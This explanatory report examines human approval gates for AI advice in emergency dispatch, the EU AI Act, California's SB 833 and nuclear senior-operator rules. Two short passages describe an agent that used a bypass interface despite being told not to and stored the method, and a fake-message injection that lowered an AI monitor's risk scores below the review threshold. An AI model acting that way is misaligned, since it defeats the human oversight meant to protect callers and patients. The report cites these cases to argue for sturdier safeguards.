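# Requiring a named person to approve AI advice in emergency response: how approval gates are designed and what the evidence shows

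## What an approval gate is, what it protects against and what it costs

A human-authority gate, or simply a gate, is a step at which a named person, the reviewer, must review advice and accept it before it can influence a safety-significant action. The reviewer has the authority to accept or reject the advice. A safety-significant action is one that can change whether people are killed or injured, such as sending fire engines. A decision not to act, such as not sending an ambulance, also counts.

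The idea predates current AI. In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank set out ten levels running from full human control to full automation. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Shneiderman criticized designers for relying on that single scale ever since. Emergency services must now decide how much control to give software that listens to calls, checks alarms or ranks patients. Some lawmakers, including the European Union's, have made human oversight of high-risk AI a legal duty.

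Suppose a man rings the emergency number because his wife is dizzy and has vomited. Software follows the call and advises the dispatcher to transfer him to a nurse line instead of sending an ambulance. If the advice is right, an ambulance stays free for somebody who needs it more, but if the woman is having a stroke, she could lose the use of an arm or die. An approval gate blocks the transfer until a reviewer, such as the duty paramedic, has looked at the case and accepted the advice under her own name. In September 2026, Seattle's city council was examining a roughly similar program, in which software prompts fire department dispatchers to route some callers to a nurse line, according to KIRO 7's local news report *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026).

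### Consent, veto, parallel review and audit

"Human oversight" can mean several arrangements, which are easiest to tell apart by what happens when the human does not respond.

At a consent gate, nothing happens until the reviewer accepts. If the AI advises transferring a caller to the nurses and the duty paramedic is busy on another line, the transfer waits. With a veto window, the action goes ahead after a set period unless a person stops it. If the paramedic has thirty seconds to object and is busy throughout, the caller is transferred. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human-factors design standard, puts these designs next to each other in its list of ten levels of automation. Their closeness on the list is misleading, because a reviewer's inattention has opposite effects in the two designs.

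Aviation researchers call the two approaches management-by-consent and management-by-exception. In the survey *Automation management strategies pilot preferences and operational experiences*, 206 airline pilots strongly preferred consent, most often giving control as the reason. Their preference shifted towards exception when time pressure or workload was high and when the task was not very critical. Emergency control rooms combine high time pressure and workload with highly critical tasks, so the pilots' answers don't clearly favour either approach there. The survey also measured only preferences, and it would take experiments to show whether consent works under time pressure.

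Under parallel review, responders get the alert at once while a person checks the advice. An ambulance sets off towards the dizzy woman while the paramedic questions her husband, and the crew turns back if the paramedic decides she doesn't need an ambulance. The check doesn't delay the response, but crews make unnecessary journeys and are unavailable to anyone else while they are out.

With a later audit, people review the AI's actions afterward and nobody checks them beforehand. IBTimes UK's *New Orleans Confirms AI Is Now Answering Certain 911 Calls* describes an AI system that answers some calls about traffic accidents by itself. It takes a call only if the caller is within 200 metres of a crash already in the dispatch system, and it handles 15 to 18 of every 20 calls about a single crash. The emergency communications district audited all of these calls during the trial phase. A spokesperson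 said the system had processed them all properly, but the district did not specify what "properly" meant. This kind of audit can protect later callers, but it comes too late to help a person whose call went wrong.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for AI in software security, allows veto plus audit only for actions that are reversible and bounded in their consequences. That condition seems sensible, and the advice not to send an ambulance fails it, because a dispatcher can still send one twenty minutes later but can't undo the delay.

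The labels in use are not much help because they are inconsistent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* classes approval of each action as "in the loop". *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024) uses "human-over-the-loop" for a hospital model whose output goes to a nurse for approval before any action, although this is clearly a consent gate.

### Design choices

A designer must first decide which actions need approval. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a scheme for governing AI agents inside companies, reserves approval for actions that are sensitive, irreversible or high in impact, such as restarting a safety-critical industrial process, and lets agents do low-risk, reversible work alone. The FAA's rule is that automation should do no more than suggest a preferred option where uncertainty and risk are greater. Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim, in a commentary for IAPP, an association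 of privacy professionals, argue that a person should review AI's consequential decisions, but that elsewhere a human check can add more errors than it removes. A dispatch centre might well require approval for advice to withhold an ambulance but not for advice to send one, because wrongly withholding an ambulance can do far more harm than sending one unnecessarily.

Dinstein and Kim observe that the right reviewer depends on the purpose of the check. The reviewer must know the subject to check accuracy and the rules to check legal compliance. England's urgent-care telephone service divides assessments between two groups of staff, using digital decision support that its researchers do not call AI. Sexton, Grimley and colleagues report in *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* (2025) that staff without clinical training make the first assessment, and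 clinicians then make a second one for about half of patients.

Naming a job title is not enough, however. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes a formal contract that an AI agent must satisfy before it acts. The contract names an accountable role, its credentials and veto rights, a deadline for answering, and measures of capacity such as the length of the reviewer's queue. A role without the capacity to answer in time does not satisfy the contract, so a duty paramedic with eleven cases waiting would not qualify as a reviewer, even if the rota lists them as one.

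The information an approver sees matters as much as who she is. If her screen shows just "no ambulance, 94% confidence", she can only agree or guess. To judge the advice, she needs the recording, the caller's own words, the patient's age and perhaps earlier calls from the same address. The FAA recommends making automated and non-automated cues equally prominent, so that users can gather evidence for and against the advice before they act. The same problem occurs, in an extreme form, with AI agents that work on people's files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about such agents, and 31 of them involve approval prompts that gave the user too little information. For example, a prompt might show a short, routine-looking command to run a script, and approving it would also authorise whatever code the script contained.

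The next choice is what technically stops the AI from acting without approval. A designer can instruct the model to always ask for confirmation first, or build the dispatch system so that the transfer command does not run until a confirmation arrives from the reviewer's own login. The two approaches look alike in a demonstration but behave very differently under stress. *Human Authority*, an unofficial page on a personal wiki about AI in nuclear operations, explains that an instruction "shapes probability, not certainty", whereas a structural block holds because the AI cannot produce the confirmation signal. Zabolotnii recounts an incident reported by the developers of an open-source agent system. Their agent found an interface that bypassed the rules of its task environment, used it despite an explicit instruction not to, and stored the method for reuse. This is a single reported incident,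 not a controlled test, but it shows that an instruction can fail.

Even a structural block leaves a gap, because the definition of a gate covers influence, and advice can influence a dispatcher before it is approved. A dispatcher who has read "no ambulance" on her screen may already sound less worried and ask fewer questions while the transfer button is still locked. Closing that gap requires withholding both the advice and the command until the reviewer releases them.

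Some approval requests will eventually go unanswered. The *Unified Policy Architecture* gives a request three possible outcomes: approval continues the action, rejection ends it, and a timeout ends it or puts it on hold. Zabolotnii is stricter, requiring that a missed review lead to deferral or a stop, never to automatic approval. Stopping is usually harmless for a company's AI agent, but in an emergency there may be no harmless way to stop. If advice to *withhold* an ambulance times out, the safe default is to send one. If a service requires approval for advice to *send* one and the request times out, a hold leaves the patient waiting. Each gated action therefore needs a specific fail-safe response, with someone made responsible for it in advance.

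A bypass is acting without completing the required review, with or without permission. Most emergency services will want an official bypass in case radios fail or the reviewer is incapacitated. It could cover only some decisions, for example by letting any dispatcher send an ambulance without review but requiring review before anyone refuses one. Unofficial bypasses appear when the gate is too much trouble. In 80 of the 290 reports on file-handling agents, users had switched on automatic approval, some of them in a setting known as "YOLO mode", because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. A bypass is different from a rejection, in which the reviewer examines the advice and refuses it. Clinical papers often call a rejection an "override", which sounds like misconduct even though a rejection may mean the gate is working as intended.

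The last part is the log. For each step, Zabolotnii's log records the time, the versions of the rules and components in use, a fingerprint of the input, the reason, the reviewer, and one of five outcomes: pending, approved, rejected, timed out or returned for change. A blank reviewer field means the review is pending and never counts as approval. An approval also lapses if the input or the context changes before the action. This rule suits emergency calls. If the husband mentions, ten seconds after the paramedic accepts, that his wife's speech has become slurred, the acceptance no longer holds and the case goes back to the paramedic.

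Any such log should yield the gate delay, which is the time between the arrival of advice and the reviewer's decision, and the catch rate, which is the share of wrong advice that the reviewer stops. The delay is the difference between two timestamps. The catch rate is much harder to measure because a wrong "no ambulance" recommendation that passed the gate shows up only later, in a hospital record or a complaint, and somebody has to look for it.

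### Protection and failure

The most obvious reason for an approval gate is that AI advice is sometimes wrong. In the studies covered by the systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, the tools rated between 2% (9 of 581) and 17.2% (151 of 877) of cases as less urgent than they were. This range is only a rough guide, because the studies defined this error differently and the tools were not making ambulance decisions. No study reported a serious adverse event attributable to the AI.

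Advice can also fit the facts in the system but be wrong for the patient. A reviewer may hear that the caller is frightened of someone in the room, or remember that he has rung twice today. The input may also be corrupted, either by a bad transcription of an unfamiliar accent or by a deliberate attempt to mislead the software. Naming one reviewer also settles who answers for the decision, which can be unclear when people share oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a planning template for human oversight, which found that in a hiring process with two official overseers, each might assume that the other had checked.

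All of this assumes that the reviewer checks the advice. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice or alerts. The FAA separates errors of commission, in which a person accepts automated decisions without cross-checking or despite contradictory information, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to notice a problem because the automation raised no alarm. A gate can help only with errors of commission. If the software never comments on the dizzy woman's call, there is no advice to review.

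Experts are also prone to automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares Airbus and Boeing and concludes that system interfaces contribute to the bias even among highly trained pilots. According to the FAA, early training may reduce commission errors among people new to a system, but is less likely to reduce omission errors or the errors of experts. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, links complacency to situations in which manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention. A busy control room fits that description. In the pathology experiment *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), time pressure appeared to make automation bias more severe, though not more frequent.

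Alert fatigue is the decline in attention to alerts when many of them are false or unimportant. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a gate that sends its reviewer five requests a day with one that sends five hundred, where a malicious request sits far down the longer queue. This comparison rests on modelling, not on observing people. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) did study people, though in office work rather than an emergency. They examined 11,429 reviews by 400 software developers who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. Between the earlier and later halves of each developer's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on the code dropped by 22% from the first tenth of reviews to the last.

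Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality and say they cannot rule out that the AI's code improved. But the size of the proposed changes stayed flat, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so general leniency does not explain the pattern. The drop in comments looks more like less checking than better-founded trust. These reviewers typically took hours to respond, whereas someone with a caller on the line has much less room for lapses in attention.

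Lack of time can make an approval gate fail even without bias, because the gate requires a second opinion and dispatchers already struggle to get one. In *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls*, an interview study that did not involve AI, dispatchers worked under a rule that 90% of emergency calls must be answered within 10 seconds. They felt compelled to cut calls short, gathered less medical history, and were less able to consult a colleague or the on-call physician when in doubt. Earlier work by the same group in Oslo found that, for stroke patients whom the centre failed to identify, the median assessment lasted only 55 seconds.

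A reviewer may also be named on the form but have no real authority. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do so. They say an overseer needs, among other things, permission, skill and the willingness to intervene. Productivity targets that reward quick acceptance weaken that willingness. If the duty paramedic has to justify every rejection to her manager but no acceptances, she will approve most of the advice.

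Finally, an action can bypass the gate. Zabolotnii cites a research system in which an AI monitor scored the risk of each proposed action out of ten and halted anything scoring 3 or more until a human decided. The researchers who ran it attacked their own system by inserting a fake message in the user's name. Because the monitor also received this message, the average score of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7. In 12 of 30 runs the score fell below the threshold, so the human never saw the request.

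### When a gate is worth its delay

The formula below combines the few quantities that determine whether a gate does more good than harm. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) used a similar approach to compare people and machines as failure detectors, calculating expected value from each one's rates of misses and false alarms and the harm done by errors. The version here is simpler and purely illustrative, and its numbers don't come from any study.

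Let q be the chance that a piece of advice is wrong, W the harm of acting on wrong advice, and G the benefit of acting on right advice. Without a gate, the average value of following the advice is (1 − q)·G − q·W. Now add a reviewer. She catches a share c of the wrong advice, so the expected harm shrinks to q·(1 − c)·W. She also rejects right advice with probability b, which forfeits G. When she accepts right advice, it arrives after a gate delay of d minutes and loses h units of benefit for each of them. The average value becomes (1 − q)·(1 − b)·(G − h·d) − q·(1 − c)·W. Subtracting the first expression from the second gives the condition under which the gate pays:

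q·c·W > (1 − q)·[b·G + (1 − b)·h·d]

The left side is the harm the reviewer prevents, and the right side is the harm she causes by refusing or delaying good advice.

In a hypothetical example, one piece of advice in twenty is wrong (q = 0.05), a wrong action does twice as much harm as a right one does good (W = 20, G = 10), and the reviewer refuses one good recommendation in fifty (b = 0.02).

| Catch rate (c) | Gate delay (d) | Benefit lost per minute (h) | Harm prevented | Cost of the gate | Does it pay? |
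|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 minute | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 | No |
| 0.50 | 15 seconds | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 | Yes |
| 0.25 | 15 seconds | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.31 | No |
| 0.25 | 1 minute | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.24 | Just |

If a reviewer catches half the errors, the break-even delay is about 40 seconds. If she catches a quarter, it falls to about eight seconds, which is barely enough time to read the advice. With these numbers, the good advice she refuses does as much harm as catching 19% of errors would prevent, so a reviewer who catches fewer than 19% makes outcomes worse even if her review is instant.

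The bottom row changes only how much harm a minute's delay does, which matters for the dizzy woman. When advice to send no ambulance is right, a minute's wait usually does little harm because it only keeps a vehicle reserved slightly longer than necessary. When advice to send one is right, the delay reduces the patient's chances. The same slow and rather inattentive reviewer can therefore be worth having for decisions to withhold an ambulance but a hazard for decisions to send one. In the extreme case of devices like airbags and pacemakers, there is no time for human intervention, as Shneiderman notes, and safety has to come from careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use.

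The AI's error rate, q, affects the result just as much. When q is 2%, the low end of the range for AI triage tools, even the reviewer who takes 15 seconds and catches half the errors fails the test, by 0.20 to 0.32. When q is 17.2%, the gate is easily worth a full minute's delay. A gate that was justified when a service installed its software could therefore stop being justified after an upgrade that lowers the error rate.

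The formula's most serious simplification is probably that it treats the catch rate and the delay as independent, when a reviewer given 15 seconds instead of a minute will presumably catch less. It also assumes that the catch rate stays steady over months of use, which the code-review findings give reason to doubt. It gives every minute of delay the same weight, although a minute matters far more in a cardiac arrest than with a sprained ankle, and it counts a stopped error as harmless even if the stroke patient had to wait during the review. An average harm of 20 can also hide a rare disaster that no service would accept, whatever the average. The formula omits the reviewer's own time and the effect on callers who queue while she reads. It also leaves out the benefits of having someone who answers for the decision and of what a service could learn about its software from well-documented rejections.

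## What the law requires: the EU AI Act and California's SB 833

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of software that classifies emergency calls or dispatches responders, but it doesn't clearly require a person to approve each recommendation. California's SB 833, which stalled in committee in August 2026, would have required a person to approve every action in advance, with an exception for agencies that found this too disruptive. Neither would make an emergency service assess whether an approval gate is worth the delay. Both texts show what lawmakers expect of reviewers, but neither has produced evidence of what reviewers achieve, because the bill never became law and the EU's duties for these systems don't apply until December 2027.

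### Which emergency software counts as high-risk

The AI Act's oversight duties apply to high-risk systems. A system can qualify as high-risk through Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas. *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*, from the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), quotes point 5(d) of the list, which covers AI intended to "evaluate and classify emergency calls by natural persons", to dispatch police, firefighters, medical aid and other first responders, or to prioritise their dispatch. Point 5(d) also covers emergency patient triage. EENA stresses that the Act does not ban such systems, though emergency services will have to review some of their practices.

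The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a consultation text, gives examples of high-risk systems. One is an assistant that listens to a live call and alerts the call-taker to signs of a life-threatening emergency. Another is software that picks out urgent calls waiting in a queue, even though the call-taker still decides what to do about them. "Calls" can include text messages and video. The software in the dizzy woman's case would clearly qualify as high-risk.

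The draft excludes tools that only transcribe calls and pick out keywords, on the ground that they don't evaluate or classify anything. This is the least convincing item in the list. A transcription tool that misses the word "slurred", or highlights "dizzy" but not "numb", can influence a dispatcher about as much as a risk score would, yet the oversight rules wouldn't cover it.

According to the European Commission, adding an approval step doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class, because the class depends on what the system is for. Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only do preparatory work. A provider can cite human involvement as evidence that the work is preparatory, but adding a reviewer isn't enough to qualify for the exemption.

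Two wildfire examples in the draft show how fine the distinction is. The draft exempts a system that interprets weather data to help decide where to position firefighters in advance, because analysts and the commander evaluate and confirm the priorities. It treats as high-risk a system that predicts a fire's path and clearly recommends how to allocate staff, even though that system also supports people's decisions rather than replacing them. A map that shades the valley most likely to burn next could fit either description, and vendors have an incentive to call it preparation so that it is exempt.

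### Whether Article 14 requires approval

*Article 14*, a page of the European Commission's online edition of the Act, gives the oversight rule as it stood after the July 2026 amendments. Providers, the companies that develop the systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use, in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system, specify measures for the "deployer" (the organisation using the system) to put in place, or do both.

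The people who oversee the system must then be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

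These are all abilities, and none requires the person to approve anything. The fourth comes closest to a gate, but software can let a paramedic reject advice without waiting for her to accept it. The word "reverse" implies that some outputs will already have taken effect when she steps in. On this reading, either a veto window or parallel review would satisfy the article.

Paragraph 5 of the same article supports that reading, because it sets out a consent gate for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd on camera, but not for emergency calls. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The paragraph adds this requirement to the ordinary oversight measures. If those measures already included approval of every output, the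 legislators would have needed to ask only for a second approver, rather than spell out the whole step.

The word "separately" also guards against the problem that Gaube and colleagues found, of two overseers each relying on the other.

This two-person rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police and border guards are presumably among the main users of remote identification, so the exception could apply to much of what the rule was meant to cover. But the judgment has to come from EU or national law, so a police force can't grant itself the exception.

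There is a decent argument on the other side, because oversight must be effective and match the risk. If the dizzy woman is having a stroke, a paramedic who can only reverse the transfer later can't undo the delay. The power to override is then of little use unless the reviewer can use it before the action takes effect. A court or regulator could therefore decide that advice to withhold an ambulance is risky enough to require a consent gate, though the same reasoning would not apply to advice to send one.

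*Recital 73*, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, similarly states that oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee built-in constraints that the system itself cannot override (the text is from the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy). Such a constraint is a structural block rather than an instruction in the model's prompt. The words "where appropriate" again leave the choice open.

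Article 14 seems best read as not requiring approval of every output, though it may require approval of some. The provider and the emergency service would then have to work out which. Relying only on a later audit looks harder to defend, because the article requires that a person be able to disregard or override the output in a particular situation, and nobody can do that unless someone is following the call as it happens.

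The article doesn't specify most of the quantities that determine whether a gate works, such as a minimum review time, a maximum queue length or the share of errors reviewers must catch. It also doesn't specify what should happen if the reviewer doesn't answer. The stop procedure must bring the system to a "safe state", but a dispatch system may not have one while callers are waiting.

The provision on automation bias is especially weak. It requires only that overseers be enabled to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the software. An overloaded paramedic may know about automation bias and accept the advice anyway, and Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how often she catches wrong advice.

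### What an emergency service must do under Article 26

Article 14 mostly addresses the software company, or "provider". The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of deployers, here the ambulance service or dispatch centre. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use and assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

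"Authority" rules out, at least on paper, the reviewer who takes the blame but can't refuse the advice. "Support" might rule out the reviewer with eleven cases waiting, if a court reads it to include enough time and colleagues. The article doesn't define either word, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. It also doesn't require a named-person gate, since a service has to assign people to oversight but doesn't have to attach a person's name to each decision.

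The duty to suspend use could be the most disruptive part for a control room. If a service has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and stop using the system. For a dispatch centre, this might mean returning to manual call-taking mid-shift, which is safe only if the manual procedure is up to date and staff still practise it. After a serious incident, the service must tell the provider immediately and then the authorities.

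Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs that are under their control for at least six months. That is a short period for measuring a catch rate, since a complaint or an inquest can take longer. The logs may also record that someone pressed "accept" but not what she had looked at.

A smaller duty is awkward to apply to emergency calls. Deployers of Annex III systems that make decisions about people, or help to make them, must tell those people that they are subject to the system. The article has no exception for emergencies and doesn't specify when or how to tell them. A recorded sentence at the start of each call would delay every caller by a few seconds, including those reporting that someone has stopped breathing. A notice on the service's website would cause no delay, but few callers would have read it.

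### When the EU duties start

The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU then amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a simplification law. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), EU institutions fast-tracked the law so that the new deadlines would take effect before the old one arrived. The amendment took effect on 27 July.

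The new date for Annex III systems is 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says this date applies to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Articles 14 and 26. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14.

Some triage software may have even longer to comply. Tools that count as medical devices can be high-risk under Article 6(1) instead of Annex III, and *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, puts the start of the high-risk rules in 2027 or 2028, depending on the category. A hospital could therefore use a dispatch tool and a triage tool that do similar work but come under the oversight rules at different times.

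### California's SB 833

SB 833, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in February 2025, was much more direct. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that July, describes the bill with the committee's proposed amendments. That version covered state agencies that use AI or automated decision systems to operate, manage, oversee or control access to critical infrastructure. The sectors included emergency services, dams, energy, health care and nuclear reactors. City and county dispatch centres are not state agencies, so the bill would not have covered them.

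Each agency would have had to make sure that a human monitored the system in real time, and reviewed and approved "any plan or action" the system proposed before it took effect. The approval requirement is a consent gate, far broader than anything in Article 14.

Under SB 833, an agency had to designate at least one employee to run the oversight mechanism, and that employee had to take annual training from the state's Department of Technology. But the person who approved the actions only had to be "a human". This person did not need the competence or authority that Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires, and did not have to sign for the decision by name.

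An agency was exempt from the approval duty if the oversight personnel determined that prior approval was "substantially disruptive to the operation of the covered AI system", but it then had to review the system's actions periodically. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defended this exemption as the flexibility agencies needed to fit oversight to their circumstances.

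Its own survey of how Californian agencies use AI partly supports that defence. The state's transport department has software that adjusts traffic signals in real time, and nobody could sensibly approve every change of a light. A bill that requires approval for *any* action, however trivial, needs to allow exceptions.

This exception is most likely to apply in an emergency. A state fire agency might use software that proposes which crews to move as fires spread. An officer can approve each move on a quiet afternoon, but when fires are at their worst, proposals may come every few seconds and crews may have to wait for her. Her colleagues could then conclude in good faith that approval is substantially disruptive, which would lift the requirement just when a wrong move could leave a town without engines. Someone would still have to monitor the software in real time, because the exception lifts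 only the approval duty, but the bill did not expressly give that person the power to stop the system.

Dropping the gate might be the right decision if delay does enough harm, but the bill's test left out how often the advice is wrong and how much harm wrong advice does. It was based on disruption to the AI system, not danger to people. It also seems to have treated each system as a whole, so an agency that found approval too slow for sending crews could also have dropped it for decisions to leave an area uncovered. US nuclear regulation, by contrast, still requires a senior operator's approval during an emergency.

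The agency's own staff would have made the finding without outside approval, and later reviews would have had no set interval. Staff would also have written the annual assessment of whether the agency complied. A summary would have gone to the Department of Technology, but the public could not have obtained it under the state's records law.

Self-assessment may be unreliable here. The committee's analysis mentions a survey in which all 198 state bodies that responded told the department they had no "high-risk" automated decision systems. The committee's staff found this hard to reconcile with the broad use of AI in the agencies that manage critical infrastructure.

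### Two versions, and how the bill ended

The Senate passed SB 833 by 37 votes to 0 on 3 June 2025, with three members absent, according to the roll call in LegiScan's *CA SB833* (2025). Sen. McNerney's office gives the vote as 36–0 in its press release *Senate approves McNerney's bill* and says the bill would be the first such law in the nation. The senators voted on an earlier text with a different exception, so the vote does not show unanimous support for the version described above.

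That text is in CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025), a bill tracker run by a Californian news organisation. In the Senate's version, the oversight duty did not apply to an existing automated decision system critical to state infrastructure if oversight would cause "an immediate pause that would destabilize that system". This exception was harder to qualify for than the Assembly's, since it excluded new systems and mere disruption was not enough. But it exempted agencies from more. An agency that qualified needed neither real-time monitoring nor approval, and did not have to carry out periodic reviews instead.

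The last amended text, of 17 July 2025, kept the "substantially disruptive" exception. In that text the duty starts "on or before" 1 July 2026, whereas the committee's analysis has "on or after", which sets no real deadline.

Two groups, Oakland Privacy and Transparency Coalition.ai, supported the bill. Oakland Privacy argued that trial and error is not an option with critical infrastructure. It also told the Senate that real-time monitoring and approval of plans and actions was "a basic premise of the EU's AI Act". This overstates the Act, which gives overseers the power to intervene but, outside biometric identification, has no general rule requiring their approval before action is taken.

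The opponents, led by the technology industry group TechNet, objected mainly to a duty to report AI incidents to the state, which amendments had added in July. Reports were due within four hours if there was an ongoing urgent threat to public safety. They argued that reports would expose confidential data, that the deadlines would distract staff from fixing the problem, and that the bill was vague about who had to report. McNerney agreed to remove the reporting system, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought this had met the opponents' main concern. Its analysis records no industry argument against human approval itself. The committee then passed the bill 15–0.

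Cost was a more plausible obstacle. An analysis for the Assembly's appropriations committee, which CalMatters reproduces, estimated that agencies might together spend tens of millions of dollars a year. The Office of Emergency Services expected to need six full-time staff, at about $4.6 million in the first year and $2.6 million a year after that. The state's fire department could not estimate its costs, but said it already used human oversight for its AI tools.

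In August 2025, the appropriations committee put the bill on its suspense file, where it holds costly measures. The tracker's last entry, for 13 August 2026, reads "Held in committee and under submission" and gives no reason. The two-year session was in its final weeks, so in practice this ended the bill.

DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure*, reported that McNerney introduced a new bill, SB 1011, in February to require human oversight of AI in electricity and gas utilities. Unlike SB 833, it did not cover emergency services.

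### The rules compared

| Rule | Who reviews | What they review | When | Exception | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26, for emergency calls, dispatch and triage under Annex III | People whom the service assigns, with competence, training, authority and support | The system's operation and output, with no express duty to approve each output | During use, with the ability to override or stop | No fixed exception, but measures vary with risk and context | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
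| EU AI Act, Article 14(5), for remote biometric identification | At least two competent people, separately | Each identification | Before anyone acts on it | Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| SB 833 as the Senate passed it | A human | The system's operation, and any plan or action it proposes | In real time, and before execution | No monitoring or approval for existing critical systems that an immediate pause would destabilise | Replaced by the July 2025 text |
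| SB 833 as last amended | A human, under a mechanism that a designated employee runs | The system's operation, and any plan or action it proposes | In real time, and before execution | Periodic review replaces approval if oversight staff find approval "substantially disruptive" | Held in committee, August 2026 |

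## Nuclear control rooms: senior operator approval in an emergency

Since 1983, the crew of an American nuclear reactor has been allowed to break the plant's operating rules in an emergency, but only after a senior operator approves. SB 833, by contrast, would have let an agency stop asking for approval when approval became too disruptive. The nuclear rule is much older than AI advice, and almost everything known about how it works comes from plants that don't use such advice.

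### Departing from the licence

A reactor's licence comes with conditions and technical specifications, which are binding requirements for how the plant runs and what equipment must be working. The people who wrote these requirements could not foresee every accident, so the safest action may sometimes be one the licence forbids.

Section 50.54(x) of the Code of Federal Regulations permits "reasonable action that departs from a license condition or a technical specification" in an emergency. The action must be immediately needed to protect public health and safety, and there must be no immediately apparent permitted action that would give adequate or equivalent protection. Under paragraph (y), a licensed senior operator, at a minimum, must approve the departure "prior to taking the action".

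Suppose a crew is losing cooling water and could replace it fastest with a pump that the specifications reserve for another purpose. If the senior operator approves, they use the pump. If she doesn't answer, they carry on with what the licence allows. This is a consent gate. While the request is pending, the crew can follow worked-out procedures, which dispatch centres often lack. Paragraph (x) exists because those procedures may not be good enough in a particular accident.

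The nuclear gate is also narrower than SB 833's. Paragraph (y) requires approval only for departures from the licence, so an operator who follows the emergency procedures doesn't need it. Requests should be rare enough that the reviewer doesn't start approving them without scrutiny.

Paragraph (y) requires approval from a person with authority, but it doesn't require a second person. A senior operator who thinks of the departure herself can also approve it. The rule therefore establishes who may decide and who is accountable for the decision, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone else checks her reasoning.

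Some equipment can affect a reactor's power without being part of its controls. Under paragraph (j) of the same section, staff may operate it only with the "knowledge and consent" of a licensed operator at the controls. A newer set of rules for commercial plants, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements*, repeats the emergency gate almost word for word but loosens this everyday one. A licensed operator only has to monitor plant conditions while someone else operates the equipment, and no longer has to consent. The change may be reasonable for newer designs, but it shows how changing a few words can weaken a gate.

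### What makes the reviewer real

The AI Act requires overseers to have competence, training, authority and support but doesn't define these terms, whereas US nuclear rules are fairly specific about all four.

According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Conditions of licenses*, the senior operator can't transfer her licence to anyone else, and it covers only the plant and controls it names. To keep it active at a power reactor, she must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts in the role every quarter. If she falls short, she must complete 40 hours of shift work under another operator's direction, including a full tour of the plant, before returning to the role. She must also go through a requalification programme, have a medical examination every two years and take part in drug and alcohol testing. A paramedic who reviews AI advice once a month, using software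 that has changed since her last shift, would not meet a standard like this.

While a reactor is operating, someone with a senior operator's licence for that unit must be in the control room at all times, and another licensed person must be at the controls. In an emergency, at least one qualified approver should therefore already be in the room, so the gate delay need not include time to find one. A site with one operating reactor needs at least two senior operators and two operators per shift. During fuel loading, a senior operator must supervise directly, and the company may not assign that person any other duties at the same time. This ban on other duties is the closest the regulations come to limiting a reviewer's queue, and it is stricter than anything in Article 26.

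In *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, proposed guidance that treats the senior operator as the lowest-ranking person who can approve a departure. This leaves a weak point in the approval requirement, because the decision passes to more senior managers if they are available, and they need neither a licence nor the senior operator's agreement. An industry template from 2004 was stricter and required the highest-ranking official to get a licensed senior operator's approval as well. The NRC replied that companies could require both approvals, but that the regulation did not.

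The NRC's reading is consistent with what it wrote when it issued the rule in 1983, and it has some merit, because an emergency director may know about conditions outside the control room that the operator can't see. But the reading loses much of the benefit of the reviewer's qualifications, since the shifts, examinations and plant tours help only if the person who completed them takes part in the decision. The template's version, which requires both approvals, seems safer to me than the rule's minimum, though it would take somewhat longer.

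### Actions that wait for nobody

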